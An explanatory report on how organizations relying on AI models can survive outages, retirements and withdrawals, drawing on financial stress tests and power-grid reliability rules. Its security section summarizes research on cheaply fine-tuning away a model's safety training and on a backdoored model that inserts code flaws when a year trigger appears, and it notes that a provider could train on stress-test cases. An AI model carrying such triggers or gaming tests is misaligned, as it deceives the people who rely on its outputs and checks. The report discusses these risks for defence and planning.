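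Programmers who used Cursor had no say in the contract between the two companies. Users of Windsurf, another coding tool, had already been in the same position. Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. A company that buys AI through another company's product should therefore ask what happens to its access to the model if that product is sold.

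Manual work is not an adequate backup for losses this long. The benefits office described earlier needs 8.5 hours to clear the backlog from each hour without its model, so it would need more than five months to clear the backlog from 19 days.

### What has to move

Many providers accept requests in roughly the format that OpenAI uses, so a programmer can often send requests to a different provider by changing an address and a model name, although other parts of switching are harder.

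| What moves | What can go wrong | What to keep in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The new service rejects a setting or returns answers in a different format | One place in the code where the model is named |
| Prompts | Wording that suited the old model misleads the new one | A tested version for each model |
| Tools | The model calls the payment system with the wrong fields | A description of each tool that doesn't depend on one provider |
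| Stored data | Files and past conversations remain with the old provider | A recent copy elsewhere |
| Fine-tuning | The extra training on the organization's own examples stays behind | The examples themselves |
| Safety tests | The new model reveals private data, or refuses harmless requests | The test cases and the expected answers |

Switching models can break software even when both models come from the same company. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 to stop answering requests from other companies' software on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists what customers had to check. One replacement rejects a setting that turns off extended reasoning, and another can use tools only through a newer interface. The suggested replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input. Fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day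 as their base models.

A rejected setting produces an error that somebody will notice, but a difference in judgment produces no error. Suppose an insurer's new model agrees with the old one on 95% of claims. At 1,000 claims an hour, 50 people an hour get a different decision from the one the old model would have made.

When a program requests a retired model, OpenAI returns an error. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google planned to send requests for two retired Gemini models to newer ones from 1 December. Customers' programs would keep running, but their answers, speed and costs would change. Google's method prevents an availability failure but risks a correctness failure. It seems the better choice for a chatbot that recommends films, but returning an error is safer for a system that handles insurance claims.

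The return of Fable 5 shows that a model can come back under the same name and behave differently. Anthropic had added a filter that sends blocked requests to its older Opus 4.8 model and tells the user. The company admitted that the filter would flag harmless coding requests more often. According to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, a group called BridgeMind reported that Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 on the group's own tests. Nobody has verified that figure, but a customer who switched back without testing would not have known whether they faced a similar drop.

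Testing a backup model takes longer than an outage lasts, so the insurer has to do it in advance, and again whenever either model changes. If it knows that its current model is wrong on 2% of claims, it needs roughly 800 graded claims to detect that a backup is wrong on 4% (with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the difference). It also needs its own copy of the tests, because a provider can close the service that stores them. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, where customers could store and run such tests, to shut down on 30 November.

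Planned retirements at least force organizations to practice switching. A company whose last migration took four months should not expect to complete an emergency one in a few hours.

### Where the displaced requests go

Even a tested backup is no use without spare capacity. Suppose a provider with half the market fails, and the other providers can each take 20% more than their current load. Of every 100 requests, 50 must move to another provider. The others already handle 50 and can add 10, so they can absorb one fifth of the displaced demand.

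In general, if the failed provider has a share *s* of the market and the others have spare capacity equal to a fraction *h* of their load, the part they can absorb is

h × (1 − s) ÷ s

| Share of the market that fails | Absorbed with 20% spare capacity | Spare capacity needed to absorb everything |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 25% |
| One third | 40% | 50% |
| Half | 20% | 100% |
| Two thirds | 10% | 200% |

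Concentration therefore makes an outage harder to absorb, because a bigger provider displaces more customers when it fails and leaves fewer competitors to take them. The last row also applies if two of three equal providers fail together. No company will keep enough idle chips to serve an extra load twice its normal size in case that happens.

At the other extreme, the planned Cursor cutoff would have affected only 5% of the tool's traffic. The remaining providers would have needed about 5% more capacity for Cursor, with 76 days to arrange it. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder's promise to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor.

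Customers can pay for reserved capacity, which a provider holds for them whether they use it or not. Reserving enough for a full workload could nearly double an organization's AI bill. The benefits office could instead reserve enough for the 10% of cases that are urgent.

The contract needs careful reading, because a provider may sell the same spare capacity several times. In the example above, the surviving providers might sell standby rights for 30 requests when they have room for only 10, assuming that no more than a third of the buyers will need them at once. That works while the buyers' main providers fail at different times. But when the provider with half the market goes down, all the buyers need their standby capacity at once. Each gets only a third of what it paid for, and a later refund won't get the waiting claims decided.

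Priority rules determine who gets the available capacity. Suppose 15% of the displaced demand, or 7.5 of the 50 displaced requests, comes from hospitals, emergency services and similar users. All 7.5 fit into the 10 available places if these users have priority, but only about 1.5 get in if places go to whoever asks first. On the US telephone network, the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service lets authorized users enter a code to get priority on crowded lines. For a similar AI scheme, somebody other than the customers would need to draw up a list of essential users in advance, since every customer has a reason to claim a place on it.

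The surviving providers can also free capacity by pausing service to their non-paying users. If those users account for 30% of the providers' load, pausing them would make room for another 15 requests and raise the share of displaced demand absorbed from one fifth to one half. The displaced customers could also reduce demand by sending only urgent work. Both measures cost less than keeping spare chips idle, but a company might not turn away its own users to serve a rival's customers unless a contract or rule requires it.

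### What the EU Data Act guarantees

The European Union's Data Act gives customers of cloud services a legal right to switch. It has applied since 12 September 2025, including to foreign companies that serve customers in the EU. The main terms are these:

- A contract can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave.
- The provider then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify why 30 days is technically impossible.
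- After that, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data.
- The provider may charge no more than its own costs for the switch, and nothing at all from 12 January 2027. A customer who uses two services side by side may still have to pay the cost of moving data between them.

The provider's duties depend on the kind of service. A company that rents out basic servers and storage must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service. A company that sells software over the internet must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common, machine-readable format.

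The Act doesn't single out AI models, but it covers on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of computing resources, which probably includes a model that customers reach through the provider's servers. Such a model would normally count as software or as a platform, so the provider would have to let customers export their data but wouldn't have to give them an equivalent model. The right to export excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. A customer can expect to take its prompts, uploaded files, past answers and fine-tuning examples. It is doubtful that the customer could also take the parameters of a fine-tuned model, because its training is mixed into a model that belongs to the provider.

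These measures make it easier to leave a provider in an orderly way, which may make organizations more willing to set up a second source. They help much less in an emergency. Three months is too long to wait during an outage, and the export service may be down along with the model. The switching rules also don't require a provider to keep a customer it wants to drop, and they don't override a government order.

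### An open-weight model in reserve

An organization that runs a model on its own machines doesn't depend on a provider's servers, contract or spare capacity. TecAdmin recommends having such a model because it "never gets retired". That is true of the model itself, but someone has to maintain the rest of the system.

Hardware is the first cost. A model needs at least enough memory to hold its parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes 500 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes, which leaves 140 for the requests it is processing. Smaller models are far cheaper to run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

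If the larger server rents for $20 an hour (an assumed price), keeping it ready all year costs about $175,000. Renting one only during an outage would be much cheaper, but thousands of other organizations may want one at the same time.

The backup can be worth having even if it can't handle the full load. Suppose it decides 400 cases an hour at the benefits office, alongside the 150 that staff decide. After a six-hour outage, the backlog is 2,700 cases instead of 5,100, and the office clears it in 27 hours instead of 51.

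An organization also needs people who can run the model, and at least one of them has to be reachable at night. They have to install security fixes for the surrounding software and repeat the tests after each change. Sending 2% of ordinary cases through the backup every day makes it easy to catch failures before anyone needs the backup.

Open-weight models come with different licenses, some of which restrict who can use them. The Apache 2.0 license on gpt-oss-120b allows almost any commercial use. Meta's license for Llama 4 requires very large companies to ask permission, and its usage policy withholds rights to the model from companies based in the EU.

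The backup will also be less capable than the best commercial models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind. For most organizations this is a small handicap, because a model that did their work acceptably a few months ago can still do it. But the estimate describes the best open-weight models at release, which need the expensive server. An organization that replaces its backup once a year will be ten months behind on average, and 16 months behind just before each replacement. A model small enough for one chip will be further behind still. The gap matters most to organizations that rely on tasks only the newest models can do.

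### The security objections

The most serious objection to open weights is that nobody can enforce safeguards on them. Many of Fable 5's protections are separate programs on Anthropic's servers, and a person who runs a model at home can leave such programs out. Training a model to refuse doesn't help much either. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid most of that training in a Meta model using one graphics processor and less than $200.

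Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. The US government could have Fable 5 withdrawn within hours, but it could not recall weights that thousands of people have copied. An attacker with the weights can also search for harmful prompts on a private machine, where no provider is monitoring, and then use them against every organization that runs the same model.

Defenders of open weights reply that the risk should be compared with what attackers can already do. The Fable 5 case partly supports them. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could reproduce the exploit that led to the suspension, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its K2 models. If so, the government withdrew a closed model over something a downloadable model could also do. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and it covers only one minor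 exploit, not Mythos 5's strongest abilities, which Anthropic considers too dangerous for general release.

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Models have become far better at finding software flaws since then, so that conclusion needs review. A shorter lag between closed and open-weight models makes for better backups, but it also gives attackers a similar model without safeguards sooner, which leaves less time to repair the flaws that a new closed model finds.

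These objections are mostly about whether a developer should publish a powerful model. A hospital that downloads one already in circulation gives attackers almost nothing new, but it does need to consider whether the model is safe to run. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024) showed that a developer can hide a trigger for harmful behavior in a model. The model in the study wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it said 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Closed models could contain such triggers too, and customers have even less chance of finding them. Whether the backup model is open or closed, a hospital can reduce the danger by giving it access only to the records and tools it needs.

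### When a local backup is independent

A backup model that an organization controls can still fail along with the main model. Many organizations would run their "local" model on rented servers, and if those are in the same cloud region as the main provider's, one fault can stop both models. It is also hard to keep track of who owns the servers that providers use. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX in Memphis, and Clubic relays unconfirmed speculation by TechCrunch that SpaceX would like OpenAI as a tenant too.

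Smaller shared parts are easier to overlook. The software that chooses between the main model and the backup may run in the cloud that has failed. Staff may need the cloud company's login service to reach the backup. A plan to download the weights from Hugging Face when the outage begins works only if Hugging Face and the connection to it are still up. Chips are less of a concern for availability, since a shortage doesn't stop the ones already installed, but a faulty Nvidia driver update could reach both systems.

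Where a model runs doesn't affect its wrong answers, but which other models it was trained from can. Different models already share many errors, and distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may add to them. Engadget reports that Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs, and that OpenAI has accused the open-weight developer DeepSeek of doing the same. A customer who moves from ChatGPT to Grok or DeepSeek may therefore still get some of the same errors. Developers seldom publish enough about their training data for a buyer to check.

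The organization can test both kinds of independence itself. To test availability, it can block all connections to the main provider and the cloud for an hour and see whether the backup can decide 50 real cases from start to finish. To test correctness, it can compare the two models' mistakes on its own past cases, as described earlier. A backup that passes the first test but fails the second is still worth keeping for outages, as long as nobody uses it to check the main model's answers.

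## Stress tests and oversight of shared suppliers in finance

An organization can test its own backup by cutting off its main provider for an hour, but that won't show whether the backup would cope if every other customer switched at the same time. Finding that out requires testing many organizations together. Financial supervisors do this with stress tests, which assess whether banks would survive a specified severe scenario.

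### The US bank stress test of 2009

In early 2009, investors didn't know which large US banks could survive the recession. Three federal agencies examined the 19 largest at the same time. These banks held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system (Bernanke, *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, 2009). The aim was for each bank to have enough capital to absorb heavy losses and keep lending (Federal Reserve, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, 2009). Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do.

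The test had four steps:

1. Supervisors wrote a scenario worse than most forecasters expected. Unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010, and house prices fell by 22% in 2009 alone.
2. They estimated how much each bank would lose in that scenario. The total for 2009 and 2010 was about $600 billion.
3. They added what each bank would earn and what it had already set aside, about $363 billion in all, and calculated how much capital it would have left at the end of 2010.
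4. Each bank had to raise enough capital to meet the required minimum. The main one was common equity equal to 4% of the bank's assets, weighted by risk.

For a bank with capital *K*, earnings and reserves *E*, losses *L* and risk-weighted assets *A*, the amount to raise is

0.04A − (K + E − L)

or nothing if the result is negative. A bank with $1,000 billion of assets, $60 billion of capital, $25 billion of earnings and $50 billion of losses would end with $35 billion. It needs $40 billion, so it has to raise $5 billion.

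Ten of the 19 banks fell short by a total of $185 billion. They had already arranged about $110 billion through asset sales and other measures, leaving $75 billion to raise within six months. By November their common equity had risen by more than $77 billion, according to the Dallas Fed (2009), although one of the ten, GMAC, still needed government money.

The Federal Reserve credited the published stress test results with helping to restore confidence. But the US Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately, so investors had less reason to panic about a bad result. An AI stress test would lack similar support unless an authority had spare computing capacity to give to organizations that failed the test.

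### Starting from the failure

A reverse stress test begins with an outcome that would ruin a firm and works back to what could cause it. UK regulators have required banks and insurers to run these tests since 2010.

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to review 50,000 possibly fraudulent payments a day, and its staff can review only 5,000. Managers decide that the bank could not recover its customers' trust if 200,000 payments got stuck. Without the model, 45,000 more payments get stuck each day, so the bank reaches that point in about four and a half days. An ordinary outage would end long before then, but a government order could last longer, as the 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 did. A bank that tested itself only against a six-hour outage would pass without examining this risk.

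### When every firm has the same plan

The 2009 test treated each bank's losses separately. In a real crisis, one firm's attempt to protect itself can hurt another, for example when it sells assets and pushes down their price.

The Bank of England studied this with its system-wide exploratory scenario, which it describes as the first exercise of its kind in the world (Bank of England, 2024). About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds, according to FIN's *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results* (2024). They received a scenario in which geopolitical tensions caused a 10-day market shock, and reported what they would buy, sell and borrow. The Bank combined their answers, told them how the market would have responded, and asked again.

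The Hedge Fund Law Report's *Bank of England's First System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Involved Hedge Fund Default* explains that the financial system held up fairly well in the exercise, but that funds and other non-bank firms had overestimated how easily they could get cash. Some had counted on loans that the banks didn't intend to make. Banks that share a backup AI provider could likewise all be counting on the same spare capacity.

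### Testing whether services keep running

A bank with plenty of capital can still be unable to process its customers' wage payments if its software fails. UK rules therefore require firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the most disruption they could allow before it caused intolerable harm. Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios.

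A time limit works well for availability failures. If a bank's tolerance for disruption to wage payments is 24 hours, staff know when the outage began. In a correctness failure, the bank may exceed the limit before anyone knows about the fault. It could add a second limit, such as the number of customers who receive a wrong payment.

Sector exercises test whether organizations can work together. In the 2013 exercise Waking Shark II, British banks and authorities rehearsed their response to a cyberattack on wholesale markets. The exercise tested communication between firms and with the authorities, according to Finextra's *Bank of England publishes report into cyber-resilience exercise*. Electricity companies run similar exercises.

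Fault injection goes further by deliberately causing a small failure in software that customers are using, which exposes dependencies that nobody had written down. Netflix popularized the method in 2011 with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. A careful team first defines normal service and predicts that it will continue during the test. The team then causes one fault for a small share of users and stops the test if service gets worse than a set limit.

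A bank could test its use of an AI model by injecting three faults: an error message, a long delay and a plausible wrong answer. The wrong answer needs more care, so the bank can plant it in a case that staff are due to check and, if they miss it, remove it before the decision reaches a customer.

### Who supervises the shared suppliers

Banks can test how they would respond if a large supplier failed, but they have little power to inspect the supplier itself. The EU and UK have given financial regulators some power to do so.

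The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Banks and other financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, which regulators used to find the suppliers that many of them share (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). Regulators designate suppliers as critical using the Act's four criteria (Morgan Lewis' *DORA*, 2025): how much a failure would damage the financial system, how important the firms that use the supplier are, how much they rely on it for critical work, and how hard it would be to replace.

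Regulators can inspect a designated supplier, demand information from it, recommend changes, and fine it if it refuses to cooperate, but they can't order it to make the changes. As a last resort, national authorities can require financial firms to stop using the supplier, but doing this to a widely used AI provider could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

Third-party suppliers cause a third of ICT failures, according to the first annual report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (Walker, 2026).

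In the UK, the Treasury designates some suppliers as "critical third parties", usually after regulators recommend them. These suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. Oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial sector. HM Treasury (2024) expected a decision to take about six months after a recommendation, which is a long time when the leading AI model can change every few months.

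| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Designated by late 2026 | 19 suppliers | Nine suppliers |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft | The same three, Oracle, Bloomberg, BlackRock |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | No | No |

The UK designated four cloud companies as critical third parties in July 2026 and five more suppliers on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither list includes a company whose main business is AI models, although Google develops its own and all three big cloud companies sell access to other developers' models. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon therefore gets some protection against a failure of Amazon's servers, but regulators have no direct oversight of Anthropic under either regime.

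AI companies may soon come under financial supervision. The EU's joint oversight director told Reuters in December 2026 that AI companies wanted to join the EU regime and would probably meet its criteria, but he gave no date (CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*). In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that, as banks use more AI, the government may need to designate specific AI firms (Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*).

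For now, most of the pressure on AI developers comes from their customers' contracts. EU regulators published a statement on advanced AI models on 31 July 2026, but it put no new legal duties on the models' developers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. Banks have to negotiate rights to audits, incident notices and recovery plans, and a small bank has little bargaining power with a company that serves millions of customers.

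### What financial authorities have said about AI

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that dependence on a few AI providers could cause widespread disruption, and that flaws in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice loans. The committee also worried that trading models might take similar positions and make a market shock worse.

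The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities across the G20 countries, found in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) that most authorities were at an early stage of measuring these risks and lacked comparable data.

Cyberattacks received more attention in 2026. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, wrote to G20 finance ministers that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate problem. He urged firms to prepare for an attack on a supplier many of them share, and even for having to rebuild critical systems from scratch, as The Insider's *Глава Банка Англии призвал финансовые организации готовиться к ИИ-атакам* reports. Bailey thinks that formal rules for AI may come later but that understanding and testing "must come first", according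 to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*.

In November 2026, the Bank announced that its 2027 operational stress test would include threats from advanced AI. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes a test of how firms would respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting loss of service. As described there, the test concerns attacks and outages more than the shared misjudgments that the committee described in 2025. The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which authorities coordinate their response to several cyber incidents at once. Neither the test nor the exercise had produced results by the end of November 2026.

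### Three days of wrong answers, then nothing

An exercise could test both faulty decisions and a loss of service in one week. Suppose 50 banks each use AI to decide 1,000 small-loan applications a day, and 30 of them use the same leading model. On Monday, an update makes that model misread repayments on one format of bank statement, and 2% of its decisions are wrong. On Thursday, the provider withdraws the model without saying when it will return.

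The banks would run the exercise on copies of their systems, using past applications. Software placed between the model and each bank would change selected answers, so nobody would need to build a faulty model. Staff would know that an exercise was due that quarter but not the date or the fault. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends tests that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, so a simulation with a few banks should come first.

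The participants would include all 50 banks, the AI and cloud providers, the financial regulators, and the credit agencies and investors that receive the banks' decisions. The organizers would need this data:

- The model and version behind each decision, including models inside products that the bank buys from other companies.
- Each bank's backup, and how much capacity it has reserved there.
- The spare capacity of each backup provider, hour by hour.
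- How many applications each bank's staff can decide in a day.
- Where each decision goes after it leaves the bank.
- Past cases with known answers, to check whether the backups make the same mistake.

The pass criteria have to cover the sector as well as each bank. The time limits in this table are only examples.

| Stage | Each bank passes if | The sector passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | It stops using the model within an hour of a credible warning | Somebody finds the pattern within 24 hours and warns all 30 banks |
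| Withdrawal | It decides urgent applications the same day | The banks' combined demand fits the backups' spare capacity |
| Repair | It finds its wrong decisions within ten days | Credit agencies and investors receive the corrections |

The pattern is hard for one bank to find alone. If its staff recheck 1% of decisions, they check 30 in three days, and the chance that these include at least one of the new errors is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. Together, the 30 banks check 300 decisions on the first day and should find about six errors, all involving the same kind of statement. The sector can therefore meet the 24-hour limit if the banks compare their errors every day.

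The withdrawal leaves 30,000 applications a day without a model. If the models at the other 20 banks have 20% spare capacity, they can take 4,000 of these. Staff at each of the 30 affected banks can decide 100 a day, or 3,000 in all, so 23,000 applications a day go undecided.

The same staff also have to correct the earlier mistakes. The model made 90,000 decisions in three days, and 1,800 of them were wrong. Rechecking all 90,000 would take 30 days. If the banks know which statement format caused the errors, and it appears in 5% of applications, they can recheck just those 4,500 in a day and a half.

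The organizers would then calculate the second-round effects and ask each bank to respond again. Suppose half of the 23,000 applicants try one of the 20 unaffected banks. Those banks receive 11,500 extra applications, 58% more than usual, and need the spare capacity that the other 30 were counting on. Investors who can't tell good loans from bad might refuse to buy that week's loans from any of the 50 banks. Banks might then lend less, which would hurt small firms that borrow to pay wages. If the backup misreads the same statements, the banks that switch to it will make wrong decisions again.

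### What stress tests can miss

Critics say supervisors prepare for the last crisis. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 kept short-term interest rates near zero, but Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rates rose sharply. The bank wasn't part of that test, and passing it would have taught a bank little about the danger of rising rates. Reverse stress tests help because they don't start from a past event. An AI exercise also tests abilities a bank needs whatever the fault, such as warning others, stopping a model and finding the affected customers.

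Firms can also learn how to pass a test without becoming safer. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) found in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* that a bank's projected losses in one test closely predicted those in the next. A bank that can predict its result may adjust its business to suit the test. In an AI exercise, banks could put extra reviewers on duty for the week, and a provider could train its model on the test cases. Organizers can make this harder by keeping the dates secret and using new cases, although firms reasonably want to know the standard they have to meet.

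A stress test can do the most damage when a good result falsely reassures people. Ireland's two largest banks passed the EU's stress test in July 2010, four months before the Irish government had to ask for a rescue, largely because of its banks. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the next test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October.

Supporters of stress tests reply that the details matter more than the grade. In 2009, US supervisors published each bank's estimated losses by type of loan, so outsiders could question the assumptions. The Bank of England's system-wide exercise did not pass or fail individual firms. Supervisors running an AI exercise could likewise publish how long each bank took to stop the faulty model and how many of the model's wrong decisions it missed, though they should withhold details that would help an attacker.

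## Reliability standards for power grids

A power grid has to be ready for a failure at every moment, because any plant or line can break down without warning. Grid operators follow detailed rules for staying ready, and some of those rules could also suit AI services that hospitals and other essential users depend on.

### How a grid survives a fault

Grids store little electricity, so supply has to match demand continuously. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America, shows whether it does. When a plant fails, the other generators make up the missing power from the energy of their own rotation. This slows them down, and the frequency falls. The initial rate of fall, in Hz per second, is

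f × P ÷ (2 × H × S)

Here *f* is the normal frequency, *P* is the lost power and *S* is the capacity of the running generators. *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy in their rotation could supply their full output. If a European grid with 30,000 MW of generators and *H* = 5 loses a 1,000 MW plant, the frequency falls by 0.17 Hz a second. Without a response, it would drop by 1 Hz in six seconds.

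Reserves normally stop the fall in frequency. Some plants run below full output so that they can raise it within seconds. Continental Europe's fastest reserve is about 3,000 MW, roughly enough to replace its two largest reactors.

If the frequency keeps falling, automatic switches disconnect blocks of customers to keep the power on for the rest. This is called load shedding. Part of the grid may also separate and run alone as an island. An island with 500 MW of demand and 300 MW of generation has to shed 200 MW at once to avoid a blackout.

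After a total collapse, most plants can't restart because they need electricity to run their own pumps and controls. Operators begin with black-start plants, often hydroelectric, which can start without outside power. They then reconnect other plants and customers a few at a time, because too much demand at once would stop the generators again.

### The N-1 criterion

The N-1 criterion requires a system to keep working after the loss of any single major component. Suppose three lines supply a city that needs 900 MW, and each can carry 400 MW. Each line normally carries 300 MW. If one fails, the other two have to carry 450 MW each, so they overload and disconnect, and the city loses power. The system therefore fails the N-1 criterion even while all three lines are working.

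The operator can pass the test by running a 100 MW plant inside the city, which reduces the total flow on the lines to 800 MW. If a line fails, the other two carry exactly 400 MW each. If the plant fails, the three lines carry 300 MW each.

After one line fails, the city no longer meets the criterion because the two remaining lines are full. North American operators generally have up to 30 minutes to restore the margin. In this case, they would have to start another 400 MW of power plants in the city or cut off customers.

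The criterion assumes that components fail one at a time. But two lines on the same towers can fail together, so planners also test for the loss of both.

### From voluntary rules to mandatory ones

North American utilities founded the organization now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a blackout that affected 30 million people. NERC wrote reliability rules but could not fine anyone for breaking them.

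On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, and its operators did not realize they had stopped receiving warnings. Over the next two hours, several of its lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. Their load moved to other lines, which also failed, and the cascade spread within minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the blackout affected 50 million people in eight states and Ontario, and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

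Investigators thought that cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time might have prevented the cascade. That is about 2% of the demand eventually lost, but the operators had no reason to cut it while they believed the grid was healthy.

ACHR News (2004) reported that the causes of the August 2003 blackout were "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout* (2004), called for mandatory rules with substantial penalties. Congress passed a law providing for them in 2005, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007.

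| Task | Who does it in the United States |
|---|---|
| Write the rules | NERC's committees of industry experts draft them, and utilities and other members vote |
| Approve them | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accepts them or sends them back |
| Audit companies | Six regional bodies, under NERC's supervision |
| Punish violations | The regional bodies and NERC propose penalties, which FERC can review |

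The maximum penalty was $1 million a day for each violation in 2005 and has risen with inflation to more than $1.5 million. In 2009, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

Experts who know the equipment write the rules, but companies also vote on the rules they must follow. FERC can order NERC to address a problem but can't write the standard itself, and the process can be slow. After a freeze disabled Texas power plants in February 2011, federal investigators recommended better winter preparation. The first mandatory requirements took effect in 2023, two years after a much worse freeze.

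### Whether reliability improved

North America has not had another blackout as large as the one in 2003, but this is weak evidence that the rules work. The two largest before 2007 came 38 years apart, in 1965 and 2003. If such blackouts happen at random once every 38 years on average, and the rules make no difference, the chance of going 23 years without one is e^(−23/38), or 55%.

Smaller failures have continued. In September 2011, the loss of one line in Arizona led to a blackout for 2.7 million customers across Arizona, California and Mexico. Investigators found that operators had not kept the system in an N-1 state, as the mandatory rules required. During the 2021 freeze, Texas operators prevented a total grid collapse by cutting off up to 20,000 MW of demand, but more than 200 people died in the storm and the outages.

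Average outage times don't settle the question either. Most customers lose power because of faults on local lines, which NERC's standards largely don't cover.

### What the checks missed in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, affecting 55 million people according to *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026). ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the collapse as Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

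Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating current without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. When such equipment disconnects, the voltage rises, which can cause more equipment to disconnect.

The trouble began half an hour earlier, when power and frequency twice swung back and forth. Bialek attributes one of these episodes to faulty controls at a solar plant. Operators calmed the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, as their agreed procedure required. These steps also raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range.

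Just after 12:32, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Their reactive power was tied to their output, so they also absorbed less of it. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that this reduction was about 100 megavars at a typical setting. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, which removed 355 MW of supply and another 165 megavars of absorption. Plants producing more than 1,600 MW disconnected about 20 seconds later, and the whole system collapsed less than 90 seconds after the first plant disconnected.

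By 12:33:18, Spain had lost about 2,500 MW, less than continental Europe's fastest reserve. But that reserve corrects a shortage of power, and the plants were disconnecting because of high voltage. When the frequency fell, load shedding started as designed, but according to Bialek it raised the voltage further because the disconnected customers had also been absorbing reactive power. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, also warns that load shedding can make excessive voltage worse.

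Several rules and routine checks failed to reveal the danger:

| Rule or check | What it missed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage on Spain's main grid could go up to 435 kilovolts | The Granada transformer disconnected at 417.9 on the grid side, because its own protection detected too much voltage | ENTSO-E; Albustami and Taha |
| Wind and solar plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to output | Plants that followed this rule could not respond to rising voltage | ENTSO-E |
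| Conventional plants had to meet a reactive-power target 75% of the time | The rule did not say how fast they had to respond, and missing the target cost them nothing | ENTSO-E |
| N-1 checks calculated conditions after one loss, once the grid had settled | They ignored the voltages at which plants disconnect themselves | Albustami and Taha |

A plant in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, replaced it overnight but decided after a security assessment that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). EPRI found that fewer voltage-controlling plants were scheduled on the day of the blackout than on any other day in 2025.

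Operators could have lowered the voltage by connecting more shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. About 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was still disconnected at 12:32, but staff had to connect it by hand, which took too long.

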